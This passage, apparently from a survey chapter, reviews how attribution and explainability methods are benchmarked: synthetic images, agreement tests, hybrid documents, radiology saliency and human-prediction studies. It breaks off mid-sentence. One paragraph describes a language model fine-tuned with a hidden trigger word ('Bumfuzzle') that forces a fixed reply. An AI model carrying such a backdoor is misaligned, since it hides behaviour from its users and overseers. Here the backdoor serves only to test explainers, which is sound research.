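A tester can change the input and see how the network's output changes, instead of inferring from the data which features the network uses. When part of a photograph is removed, whatever replaces it may itself affect the output. The designer of an artificial image can avoid this by redrawing the scene without that part.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) takes this approach with 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings on a common body, and the lighting, viewpoint and background objects vary at random. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds. Some of the training birds have parts missing, so the network has already seen incomplete birds before it is tested. For those training images, every species that has all the remaining parts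 counts as a correct answer.

The importance of a part is the change in output when it disappears:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $S_j$ is the part, $x \setminus S_j$ is the image without it, and $f$ is the network's score for a given species. If the score falls from 8 to 3 without the beak and from 8 to 7 without the feet, $g$ is 5 for the beak and 1 for the feet. The test sums the explainer's attributions over the pixels in each part and checks whether these sums rank the parts in the same order as $g$.

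Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of explainers and networks. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with different types of network. LIME was about as good at finding the important parts, but poor at showing how important each one was. All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by importance. Which explainers did better also depended on the network, so a test on one network would not have settled the comparison.

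In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to three other kinds of data. They argue that $g$ stays valid even if the network is inaccurate or relies on the wrong things, because $g$ comes from the network's own behaviour.

- *Binary images.* They reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes and dropped three species that differed from others only in colour. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89.
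- *Time series.* They traced each silhouette's outline and recorded the distance from its centre at every point, which turns a bird into a series of up to 1,251 numbers. To remove a wing, they removed it from the image and traced the outline again. The F1 score here was only 0.63.
- *Tables.* Each row has three features between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether $0.5\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1)+0.25\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2)+0.125\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3)$ exceeds 0.6. Instead of removing a feature, they lowered it by one step. The F1 score was 0.98.

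They tested nine explainers, including two versions of T-SHAP, which adapts SHAP to time series. RISE covers random parts of the input and records the output, and LORE generates inputs near the original and derives its explanation from them. The table gives the average overlap between each explainer's distribution of importance and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Explainer | Binary images | Time series | Tables |
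|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (window) | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP (region of interest) | – | 0.386 | – |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no explainer is consistently faithful across the three kinds of data, but their results are weaker evidence against the explainers than they appear. Gradient's score of 0.980 on tabular data was nearly guaranteed, because lowering a feature by a hundredth and recording the change in output is almost exactly how one would estimate a slope, which is what Gradient reports. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and Kernel SHAP were measuring the effect of replacing a feature with zero, which is a different quantity. The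 same clash of conventions affects tests on readable models.

On images, the ranking depends on the choice of score. The overlaps vary so much between images (the standard deviation for Integrated Gradients is 0.430) that the gap between 0.380 and 0.342 means little. A second score measures how well an explainer separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and guessing would score 0.5. LIME, which ranks last by overlap, has the highest second score at 0.932, followed by Kernel SHAP at 0.848, while the other four are between 0.500 and 0.573. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the two high scores to the software that divides the image into regions for LIME and Kernel SHAP, because it separates the bird from the background before either explainer runs.

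Kernel SHAP's result of 0.007 on time series is harder to excuse. The paper suggests that the method did poorly because it treated each of the many time steps as an independent feature, and perhaps also because it was given only a small set of reference data to save computing time.

### When either part is enough

A more basic weakness of removing one part at a time is that it can miss parts the network uses. Suppose a network gives a species a score of 1 if it detects either the right beak or the right tail, and 0 if it detects neither. A complete bird scores 1, and removing either part alone leaves the score at 1 because the other part is enough. Both parts therefore get $g = 0$, even though they are the only parts the network uses and removing both lowers the score to 0.

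An explainer that rates both parts as irrelevant would get full marks here, while SHAP would lose marks for giving them 0.5 each. The greedy method in Ribeiro and colleagues' test of LIME failed on decision trees for the same reason, but here the error is in the reference answers rather than in an explainer. If the network needs both parts, the reference answers overstate their importance instead. Removing either part takes the score from 1 to 0, so each gets 1, and their total of 2 is twice the score being explained.

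This kind of redundancy is probably common in FunnyBirds. The available parts allow 2,592 combinations, and Hesse and colleagues picked 50 at random. About two thirds of these species should differ from every other species in at least two parts. If any one part is removed from such a bird, the other four still identify it, and the network learns from the training images to give the same answer. The test still ranks the parts because it uses raw class scores, which can fall without changing the answer. But for many birds, the ranking may reflect differences that had no influence on the classification.

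Hesse and colleagues put "ground-truth" in quotation marks and explain that their measure assumes the network processes each part individually, which need not hold in general. They think it is too early to test anything beyond individual parts, since most explainers also report one score per feature.

They also have tests that cope better with redundancy. In one, they work out every set of parts that is sufficient to identify a species, and compare the explainer's highlighted parts with the set that fits best. A bird recognisable by its beak or its tail would then have two acceptable answers. However, this test again relies on accuracy. It assumes that a network that classified the bird correctly used at least one of the sets, and it cannot show which. Two further tests run the network on altered images. The first keeps only the highlighted parts and checks that the answer stays the same,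 and the second deletes only those parts and checks that the answer changes. An explainer that highlighted the beak alone would pass the first and fail the second, because the tail would still be there.

Lee and colleagues use a different rule for their hand-built "either is enough" networks. They switch off all the active features together and divide the change in output equally among them, so two redundant features each get half. This works because they built the network and know its logic. With a trained network, a tester could remove the parts in every combination, which for five parts means only 32 versions of each bird. That would reveal the redundancy, but the tester would still have to choose a rule for turning 32 outputs into five scores.

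### Whether artificial tasks are too easy

Camburu and colleagues raise an objection separate from redundancy, which is that artificial tasks may produce networks that are unusually easy to explain. The orange skin task seems to support this, since all six explainers performed almost perfectly on it, leaving little difference between their scores.

A simple rule doesn't guarantee a simple network, however. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to give one fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They made two versions, and both gave the reply every time the trigger appeared, but the more heavily trained one had lost most of its ability at school mathematics. They scored explainers by comparing the attribution of the trigger word with that of the other words. On the heavily trained version, deleting one word at a time scored 1.000,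 Shapley sampling 0.669, LIME 0.367 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. On the lighter version, which could still do school mathematics, no method scored above 0.078.

Those low scores may not mean that the explainers were wrong. Deleting a word and measuring the change in output, which is the FunnyBirds procedure applied to text, also fell from a perfect score to almost nothing. This suggests that many other words affected the lighter version's output, even though the designers' rule mentions only one. The designers' answer was least reliable for the network that had kept more of its ordinary abilities.

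Hesse and colleagues accept that their birds are not fully representative of natural images, and recommend testing on natural images as well. They tried more realistic backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed, so they kept the simpler version. They mainly defend the test by arguing that it remains useful as long as explainers perform poorly even on networks trained on these birds. That is a fair answer to the objection that the task is too easy, although some of the poor performance may be due to redundant parts rather than the explainers.

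## Assuming that an accurate model uses sensible evidence

This assumption lets testers get reference answers for real networks and real data with very little manual work. A parser can mark the subjects of a million sentences without human annotators, and a collection of reviews already comes with ratings.

For some tasks, it is also hard to see what else the network could be using. A network choosing between "is" and "are" must determine whether the subject is singular or plural, and the obvious evidence is the subject itself. A film review, by contrast, contains many clues to its author's opinion, and a classifier might do well with any of them.

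### Finding the subject of a verb

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) based a test on this idea in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They took Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had annotated automatically, cut each off just before its verb, and trained four recurrent networks, which process words in order and carry a memory forward, to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. In "the children with the telescope are home", the noun nearest the verb is singular, so a network that relied on that noun would wrongly predict a singular verb. Linzen and colleagues had found that an LSTM, one type of recurrent network, could predict the verb's number with over 99% accuracy. Poerner and colleagues argue that a network this accurate must use the subject, even when it is far from the verb.

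They gave each explainer two scores, both of which depend only on its top word, the one with the highest attribution for the predicted number:

$$\text{hit}_{\text{target}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the top word is the subject}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\text{hit}_{\text{feat}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the top word is a noun with the predicted number}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

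They used the target score only where the network was right, and the feature score everywhere. For "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", an explainer that picks "link" gets both points, and one that picks "editor" gets only the feature point. Under their formula, picking a present-tense verb would also earn the feature point.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Decomposition measures how much of each word's contribution to the network's memory remains at the end. Occlusion replaces a word with zeros and records the change in output. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced in the same paper, adapts LIME to text by running the network on stretches of one to six consecutive words.

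The table gives each network's average target score over roughly 1.4 million correct predictions. The last column gives the range of the feature score across the four networks on about 20,000 wrong predictions. The GRU is related to the LSTM, and the QGRU and QLSTM are variants that process short stretches of text by convolution.

| Explainer | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM | Feature score, wrong predictions |
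|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.52–0.63 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52–0.63 |
| Decomposition | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.52–0.63 |
| Occlusion | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.44–0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.46–0.54 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.34–0.46 |
| LIMSSE | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.52–0.55 |
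| Gradient size | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.09–0.19 |
| Always the word before the verb | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.21–0.27 |
| Random word | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.12–0.13 |

LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent. LIMSSE did no better than always picking the word before the verb, because it cannot detect a connection longer than six words. In one long sentence, it highlighted every singular noun regardless of grammatical role. Always picking the word before the verb scored about 0.66, so the subject came right before the verb in about two thirds of the sentences, and much of the test is easier than the telescope example suggests.

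Including wrong predictions makes the test harder to pass by grammar alone. A program that ignored the network and just located the subject would have a perfect target score, but it would score almost zero on wrong predictions, because the subject then has the opposite number from the one the network predicted. No explainer scored above 0.63 on wrong predictions. However, the expectation is also less reliable for these sentences, since a network that has made a mistake may not have relied on a noun at all.

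Poerner and colleagues admit that the subject is not always the only clue. In "few if any events in history [are]", the word "few" is a reasonable sign of a plural, but an explainer that picks it gets no points. Words like "a", "these" and "each" raise the same problem, since a network could get "a box of old letters [is]" right from "a" alone. The 99% accuracy shows that a network nearly always recovers the subject's number, but it doesn't show which word the network uses.

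Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) have since run the test on much larger models. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, they used 29,000 real sentences with BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. They explained the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, and counted a success if either of the two top-ranked tokens (words or pieces of words) belonged to the subject. On the smaller Llama model, AttnLRP, a version of LRP that also passes shares back through the attention weights, succeeded on 88% of sentences. ALTI-Logit, which tracks what each token contributes through the attention layers, succeeded on 69%. On the smaller GPT-2 model, ALTI-Logit did better, with 87% to AttnLRP's 71%. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families.

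### Hybrid documents

Poerner and colleagues designed a second test for tasks such as topic and sentiment classification, where a short phrase can settle the answer:

1. Split the test documents into sentences and shuffle them.
2. Join ten sentences at a time into a hybrid document.
3. Run the network on the hybrid, and discard it if none of its sentences comes from a document with the predicted label.
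4. Give the explainer a point if its top word comes from a document with that label.

They trained five networks on Yelp reviews, which are positive or negative, and five on newsgroup posts, which cover 20 topics. The discarding step removed fewer than 0.1% of the hybrid reviews but 14–20% of the hybrid posts. LIMSSE did best overall, scoring 0.91–0.94 on reviews and 0.83–0.89 on posts. LRP scored 0.84–0.92 on reviews and 0.79–0.89 on posts. Picking a word at random scored about 0.2 on posts but nearly 0.7 on reviews, because reviews have only two labels and the predicted one usually applies to most of the sentences. Gradient size did about as well as random picking on reviews.

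This test requires a weaker assumption than the agreement test. Poerner and colleagues assume only that, *on average*, the most relevant word comes from a document with the predicted label. A positive review may contain negative sentences, and almost certainly contains neutral ones. Suppose "The waiter was rude" comes from a positive review and ends up in a hybrid that the network classifies as negative because of the word "rude". An explainer that highlights "rude" is right but gets no point, because the word came from a positive review. One miss is therefore very weak evidence about an explainer's quality, and only averages over thousands of hybrids are worth comparing.

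In another respect, the hybrid test assumes less about the network, because the evidence can be a shortcut as long as it comes from the right sort of document. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network has probably learned to connect it with that topic. A human annotator did not mark it as relevant, but an explainer that highlights it in a document classified as electronics will usually earn the point in the hybrid test.

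The test is imprecise because any word in the right sentence counts, even "the". Poerner and colleagues also compared explainers with lists of relevant words that people wrote for 188 posts. With the QGRU, decomposition scored 0.79 on hybrid posts but only 0.36 against the lists (a random word scored 0.19 and 0.09). They think decomposition credited neighbours of the important words, so it would often pick the wrong word in the right sentence.

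### Ten words from a film review

Chen and colleagues ran a related test of L2X with human judges. They trained a convolutional network on film reviews averaging 231 words, and it classified 90% of test reviews correctly. L2X then picked ten words from each review. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw only those words and judged whether the review was positive or negative. On 500 test reviews, their averaged judgements agreed with the network 84.4% of the time. The comparable figure for people who read the whole review, taken from an earlier study, was 83.3%. In a separate experiment, where L2X picked one sentence per review for a different network, agreement was 77.4%.

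Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the key words "convey an attitude toward a movie", so people can infer the sentiment from them. They consider this partly confirmed because the network, given only the ten key words, repeated its original prediction for over 90% of reviews. This is decent evidence that the ten words were enough for the network and for people, but it doesn't show that both relied on the same words among the ten.

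Two problems weaken the comparison with full reviews. The gap of 1.1 percentage points is smaller than the sampling error for 500 reviews, which is about 1.6 points. People could also judge a review neutral, either because the ten words conveyed no sentiment or because positive and negative words balanced out. Chen and colleagues put these reviews in neither class when they computed accuracy, and they don't report how many there were. If they left them out of the total, choosing uninformative words would not lower an explainer's score. With 50 neutral reviews, for example, 84.4% of the remaining 450 would be only 76% of the full 500.

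A more serious problem is that the network was usually right, so anyone who works out a review's true sentiment will usually agree with the network. An explainer that ignored the network and picked the most opinionated words in each review would probably do very well. Only the reviews the network misclassified, perhaps 50 of the 500, could expose such an explainer, and they have little effect on the overall average.

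### Objects and lesions

Image studies usually assume that attribution should fall on the object the label names or, in medicine, on the lesion. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven explainers this way in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They trained networks on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test images to provide the reference answers. Three other radiologists did the same task, which gave a human score to compare the explainers with.

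One measure was the overlap between the explainer's highlighted region and the reference outline, as a share of the total area the two cover. The other was the hit rate, or how often the explainer's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the outline. Saporta and colleagues scored only images on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so that the network's missed diagnoses would not lower the explainer's scores.

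Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer, generally did best. In the 2022 version of the preprint, its overlap was still 26.6% worse than the radiologists' on average, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes, or appeared in several places. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% better than the radiologists'. That result reflects radiologists' disagreement over where consolidation ends at least as much as it reflects Grad-CAM's performance.

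The most awkward result concerns support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network was excellent at detecting them, with an AUROC of 0.969, which is the probability that it scores a random image with a device above a random image without one. Yet Grad-CAM's hottest pixel fell on the device only 36% of the time. The heat map may be too coarse to locate a thin tube well, or the network may have recognised something that tends to accompany the devices, such as the look of a bedside X-ray. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the network or the explainer is responsible for such scores.

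A more recent use of the test has the same problem. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 heat maps that Grad-CAM had produced for a network trained on three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The paper compares these maps with the attention maps of a new network and concludes that the new network is easier to explain. But the comparison changes both the network and the explanation method, so the poor Grad-CAM maps could mean that the old network ignored the lesions or that Grad-CAM misplaced them.

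### Reading a low score

A little algebra makes the ambiguity clearer. Let $p$ be the share of inputs on which the network really relies on the expected evidence. Let $a$ be the share of those inputs on which the explainer points to that evidence, and $b$ the share of the other inputs on which it points there anyway. The explainer's score is then

$$s = pa + (1-p)b$$

The tester observes $s$ but doesn't know $p$, $a$ or $b$. LIMSSE's 0.62 on the GRU could come from a network that always relied on the subject ($p=1$) and an explainer that missed it 38% of the time. It could equally come from a network that relied on the subject in 62% of sentences and an explainer that was always right ($p=0.62$, $a=1$, $b=0$). Here, LIMSSE's six-word limit is a separate reason to blame the explainer, but usually the tester has no such reason.

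High scores are ambiguous too, because a program that always names the subject has $a=b=1$ and scores 1 regardless of what the network does. A perfectly faithful explainer scores only $p$.

Poerner and colleagues advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, but argue that they are still valid for comparing explainers. Comparing explainers on one network holds $p$ fixed but not $b$, so an explainer biased towards sensible-looking words can still score higher than a more faithful one. Large gaps, like the one between LRP and gradient size, are probably safe to act on, but I would not say the same of a gap of a few points.

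Comparisons between networks are worse, because $p$ may change. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* finds that the overlap between heat maps and experts' outlines on chest X-rays varies substantially between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. In the experiments by Arras and colleagues, Gradient found the subject for 78% of sentences on the smaller BERT and 28% on the smaller Llama, where guessing would score 24%. Gradient may explain Llama poorly, or Llama may rely on more words. ALTI-Logit gave a lot of weight to the marker that opens Llama's input. The test counts that as a mistake, but it cannot rule out that Llama used the marker.

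Sometimes the reference answers are wrong. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had taken the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when the verb belonged to a different one. ALTI-Logit's score on the smaller GPT-2 was about 0.60 on that benchmark and 0.81 with corrected answers. (The score is the average of one divided by the subject's rank, so 1 is perfect.) They also tried a measure that requires a positive attribution for the subject and a zero or negative one for every other word. All the explainers did about as badly as guessing or worse, and Arras and colleagues concluded that the requirement was at fault. That seems right, but testers should also be ready to suspect such a requirement when only some explainers fail.

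### When the assumption is safest

The score is much more informative if the tester has good reason to think $p$ is high. If the network relied on the subject in at least 95% of sentences, an explainer that scored 0.62 must have missed it in at least a third of those sentences.

One way to raise $p$ is to remove the alternative clues. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on template sentences, each with one unambiguous subject. Any distracting nouns between the subject and verb are randomly singular or plural, and the sentences contain none of the redundant grammatical clues of ordinary English. To check what the network was doing, the experimenters blocked the single attention link that carries information from the subject to the verb. In three of four training runs, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level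 expected from guessing. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through an earlier layer, so blocking one link was not enough. This experiment supports the assumption far better than accuracy alone does, but it uses a two-layer network and artificial sentences, and so gives up the realism that made the approach attractive.

Altering real sentences sacrifices less realism. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tests language models on sentences with a distracting phrase between subject and verb, and on versions of some of them without the phrase. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would do well on the versions without the phrase but fail whenever the distracting noun differed in number from the subject. A tester could also change "children" to "child" and nothing else, then keep only the sentences for which the network's prediction flips. That would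 remove many of the cases where "few" or "these" was enough to predict the verb. It would still not prove that the subject mattered more than any other word, which is what the target score requires. Chest X-rays can't be edited this simply, because something has to replace the lesion.

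## Asking people to judge explanations or to predict the model

Researchers use "human evaluation" for two different tasks. In the first, people judge explanations, which measures plausibility. They either rate the explanations or mark the words they think matter, and a tester compares those words with the ones the explainer picked. In the second, people predict the model's output, which measures whether an explanation conveys how the model behaves.

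### Ratings and marked words

Testers usually score an explanation by how much its top words overlap with the words annotators marked. Suppose annotators mark "very" and "good" in "The movie was very good.", and an explainer's top two words are "good" and "movie". Only "good" is on both lists. Precision is the share of the explainer's words that annotators marked, which is 1/2. Recall is the share of marked words that the explainer picked, which is also 1/2. The two lists contain three different words and share one, so their overlap is 1/3.

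The target model appears nowhere in this calculation, so an explainer that correctly reveals a shortcut loses marks.

This procedure is efficient because annotators mark each text only once, and a tester can then score any number of explainers against the same marks, whereas a prediction study needs new answers for each explainer. Plausibility is also worth measuring for its own sake, because a loan applicant who can't understand a refusal notice can't act on it, however faithful it is.

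Instructions can steer raters away from judging the model instead of the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked students to answer "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7, and told them to ignore whether the prediction was correct. The ratings did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect predictions, so the students seem to have followed the instruction. But a student who sees only the input, the output and the explanation cannot check whether the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

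### The prediction task

The prediction task has two versions. In *forward simulation*, participants predict the model's output for new inputs. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for an edited version of that input. A forward test with a no-explanation baseline goes like this:

1. Participants study some inputs with the model's outputs, but no explanations.
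2. They predict the model's outputs for a set of new inputs. Their accuracy is the baseline.
3. They return to the inputs they studied, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Suppose participants get 70% of their predictions right without explanations, 78% after seeing explainer A's output and 74% after seeing B's. A has added 8 percentage points and B has added 4. Without the baseline, the tester would know only that both groups were right about three quarters of the time, and might credit the explainers with knowledge the participants already had.

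The gap between A and B may also be due to chance. With 100 predictions per group, a difference of 4 points has a standard error of about 6 points. The tester would need roughly 900 predictions per group for the gap to be twice its standard error. If each participant made many predictions, the tester would need more, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

Camburu values the prediction task for its resemblance to real use. The task also needs no theory of what a correct attribution is, because the tester checks every answer by running the model. But it tests the explanation and the reader together. A perfectly faithful explanation that nobody can understand won't improve people's predictions, so a poor result doesn't prove that an explainer is unfaithful.

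### Rules against weights

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, used the task to compare LIME with their new explainer. They worried that readers would apply a LIME weight where it doesn't hold. For example, if LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a review that contains "not bad", a reader may expect "not" to count as positive in "not good" too.

An *anchor* is a rule that states when it applies, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". Formally, a rule $A$ that holds for the input $x$ is an anchor if

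$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\bigr]\ge\tau$$

Here $D(z\mid A)$ is the distribution of perturbed copies $z$ that satisfy the rule, and $f$ is the target model. With $\tau=0.95$, $f$ must give at least 95% of those copies the same output as the original, so an anchor is a sufficient subset with a stated tolerance.

The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They worked with two models of tabular data, one predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and the other whether a released prisoner will be rearrested. For each model, a student browsed ten predictions and then predicted the model's output for ten random test cases. The student did the same for ten more cases after seeing one explanation, and for another ten after seeing two. Each student saw LIME's explanations for one model and anchors for the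 other.

The students were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision is the share of their predictions that were correct, and coverage is the share of cases for which they made one. The table includes the published figures and the product of precision and coverage, which is approximately the share of all cases the students predicted correctly. All numbers are percentages.

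| Explanations seen | Income: precision | Income: coverage | Income: right overall | Rearrest: precision | Rearrest: coverage | Rearrest: right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 79.6 | 44 | 83.1 | 63.5 | 53 |
| One from LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 61 | 98.1 | 55.4 | 54 |
| One anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 43 | 97.8 | 24.6 | 24 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 71 | 72.9 | 63.1 | 46 |
| Two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 54 | 95.8 | 45.4 | 43 |

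Anchors usually made the students more precise and faster. After one explanation, they took an average of 13 seconds per income prediction with an anchor and 28.5 with LIME. The students also predicted how a third model would answer questions about two images. Their precision was 93.0% and 98.9% with anchors, against 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME. For the first image, they were less precise with LIME than with no explanation (61.5%).

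LIME, however, did better than anchors in every comparison, including both images, when scored by the share of all cases predicted correctly. By that measure, students shown one anchor did no better on income than students shown no explanation, and much worse on rearrests. Which method wins therefore depends on how the tester scores "I don't know". Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people who often think they know what a model will do, and are often wrong, hardly understand it. That is a good reason to care about precision when confident mistakes are harmful, but scoring by precision favours explanations that cover very few cases.

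The samples are also small. If the students split evenly, 13 of them saw anchors for the rearrest model. They gave 130 responses after the first anchor, but only about 32 of those were predictions. LIME's fall from 98.1% to 72.9% after a second explanation may be partly noise.

### Isolating the effect of explanations

Hase and Bansal designed their study to close such loopholes. They made participants predict every case, measured a baseline on the same cases, and kept the explained examples separate from the test cases in the forward test. They also balanced the forward test's cases so that the model was right on half of them.

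Thirty-two undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics, took the tests in person and gave 2,166 responses. One target model classified film-review excerpts and the other predicted income. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and could not look back at them while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they saw up to 32 inputs with their true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output after an input was edited. Half the edits changed the model's output.

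The students saw LIME, anchors or one of three other kinds of explanation. The decision-boundary method shows a short series of edits that would flip the model's output. The prototype method uses a network that classifies each input by its similarity to stored examples, and it shows the closest example. The composite method combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval. Each response counts twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

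| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
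| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes are clearly above zero: LIME's on tabular data and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test. Either could be a false positive, since twenty comparisons at the 5% level would yield one on average if no method worked. The prototype method also explains its own network's predictions, so its success is weak evidence about post-hoc explainers. Hase and Bansal urge caution because the intervals are wide. The other methods may still help, but by too little for this study to detect.

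In one counterfactual item, the model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid" made the prediction negative. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited sentence. LIME listed all three changed words, but with weights so small that nobody would have expected the prediction to flip. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people saw explanations.

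The study also found no evidence that students' ratings of the explanations indicated how well they could predict the model. On the film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite explanations were among the best rated in both domains, but they improved accuracy by only 0.3 points on tabular data. So a tester who collects only ratings may pick an explainer that doesn't help people predict the model.

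### Explanations of known faithfulness

If better explanations don't improve people's predictions, the prediction task is a poor test of explainers. To check whether they do, a researcher has to know in advance how good the explanations are. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this possible by simulating both the data and the classifier. They showed 200 participants line graphs of time series, each with a highlighted region. The overlap between this region and the part of the series that determined the classification was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and each participant saw only one level.

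Participants predicted whether the classifier would choose class A or class B. They had 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it. The series were meaningless, so nobody could rely on what they knew about birds or films. Baer and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but fell no further between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less faithful explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants did much better than chance.

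This supports using the task to detect large failures of faithfulness. It also suggests that two explainers can tie even if one is noticeably more faithful, and that most of the differences in a small study may come from who happened to take part. However, the highlights were artificial, and a real explainer's errors may not look like a shifted region.

### Choosing the better classifier

In their paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues instead asked people to choose between two classifiers of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. One was the classifier that relied on words like "Posting". For the other, the researchers removed many of the words that would not generalise from the training data. They then measured accuracy on 819 web pages about each subject.

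| Classifier | Original test posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier scored higher on the original test set. Ribeiro and colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers saw both classifiers' explanations of the same posts side by side, with at most six words per explanation and six posts per person. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy word-deletion method. The researchers picked the posts either at random or with a procedure that covers as many important words as possible without repetition. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants.

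People were good at finding the better classifier in all four settings. LIME did better than the greedy method, and choosing the posts carefully helped a lot.

This is evidence of some faithfulness, because an explainer that ignored the model would highlight the same words for both classifiers, and people would choose correctly only half the time. But people can choose correctly even when most of an explanation is wrong. If five of the six highlighted words were wrong and the sixth was "Posting", many people would still correctly reject the worse classifier. The greedy method also passed, despite its poor recall on decision trees. People chose by asking whether the words had anything to do with religion, so the test works only if the worse model's evidence looks odd. They would miss a model that relied on a sensible-looking shortcut, even if the explanations were perfect.

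In a follow-up, Mechanical Turk workers marked words for deletion from the worse classifier's training data, and after three rounds the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. LIME's output was therefore useful for repairing this classifier, but the explanations may still have been incomplete. Deleting any word that misleads the model could help, even if the worker hadn't seen the most important ones.

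### Language models in place of people

Testers can avoid the cost of participants by asking a language model to make the predictions. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind for systems in which a language model chooses explanation tools, runs them and writes up the results. The target models are three policies that play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Training rewarded one for finding diamonds and another for collecting items, and penalised the third for attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios combines a policy, a game state and a question, such as why the policy is making a pickaxe instead of a sword.

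The benchmark scores an answer as follows:

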